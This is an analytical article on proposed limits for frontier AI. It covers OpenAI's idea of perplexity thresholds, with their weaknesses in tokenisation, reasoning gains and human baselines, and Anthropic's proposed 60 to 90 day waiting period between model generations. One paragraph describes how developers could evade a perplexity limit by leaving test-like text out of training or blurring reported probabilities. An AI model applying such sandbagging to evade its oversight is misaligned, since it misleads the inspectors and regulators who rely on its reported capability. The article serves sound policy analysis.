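Perplexity has advantages over counting operations. If researchers find a more efficient way to pretrain a model, they can make an equally good model with fewer operations, but perplexity still measures how well the model predicts. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers perplexity to computation for this reason. Perplexity also varies continuously, so developers can see when they are approaching a threshold.

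A score depends on the text used to test the model. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't read, and a model trained mainly on novels would do badly on that code even if it wrote well. Scores also depend on how the software divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the word "monitoring" equally well, each giving it a probability of 1/16. The first treats the word as one token and has a perplexity of 16. The second splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 1/4, and has a perplexity of 4.

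Mustafa Suleyman, now head of AI at Microsoft, suggests comparing companies by bits per byte, which divides a model's total uncertainty by the length of the text. In the example, both models need four bits for a ten-letter word, or 0.4 bits per byte. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft also tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data, using the same way of dividing text, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. Two companies can therefore produce comparable scores if they cooperate, although each still measured its own model.

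A bigger problem is that perplexity does not capture some gains in capability. OpenAI acknowledges that letting a model reason at length makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. From OpenAI's published graph, thezvi finds little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, released around the same time as GPT-5.2, more than double GPT-4's total score. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have permitted nearly all of that improvement. Detecting it would have depended on the "other evaluations", which OpenAI has not specified.

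Equal drops in log-perplexity don't represent equal gains in ability. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell from 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to 0.91 with GPT-4, and a further fall of the same size, from 0.76 to 0.68, would reach the range in which Pachocki expects surprises. No model can reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows how low the floor is. The fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but about 17% if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring large leaps in intelligence, which makes it hard to say how much a given limit would improve safety.

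Perplexity also does not provide the comparison with people that Altman and Brockman's first principle requires. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people play the same prediction game, and they did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. AI surpassed people on this measure years ago, when it was still poor at most work. A rule about how much smarter than people a system may become would need a different scale, with a human baseline.

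A perplexity limit would also give companies close to it a reason to make their models look worse, whereas they usually want high benchmark scores. A company could train its model without the kind of text used in the test, or have its software blur the model's probabilities before reporting them. An inspector would need access to the model itself and a secret set of test passages. OpenAI's post does not name an inspector, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman also named no first limit and no penalty for breaking the rules. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said that the details would matter a lot, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

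### Amodei's waiting period

Also on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation that would slow AI development without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

The last principle is close to OpenAI's. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei's call to block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. Anthropic prefers capability tests to perplexity, but thezvi complains that it has not named a concrete metric of its own. Amodei goes further than OpenAI on enforcement. He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations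 they license, with authority to keep an unsafe model off the market, though he leaves the choice of agency to legislators.

The speed limit Amodei calls for would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable successor, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait, which would allow about 26 generations a year by the same calculation.

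An inspector can check a date far more easily than a level of intelligence, and OpenAI and Microsoft had also turned to dates for their contract. But a waiting period doesn't limit the size of each improvement, so a company could make a very large one and still comply. It also needs a rule for which models trigger it. Asianet Newsable describes the trigger as a "significantly more capable" model. A company could release a string of small updates and claim that none was significant, and a regulator would then have to decide how much more capable the latest model was than the one from three months earlier.
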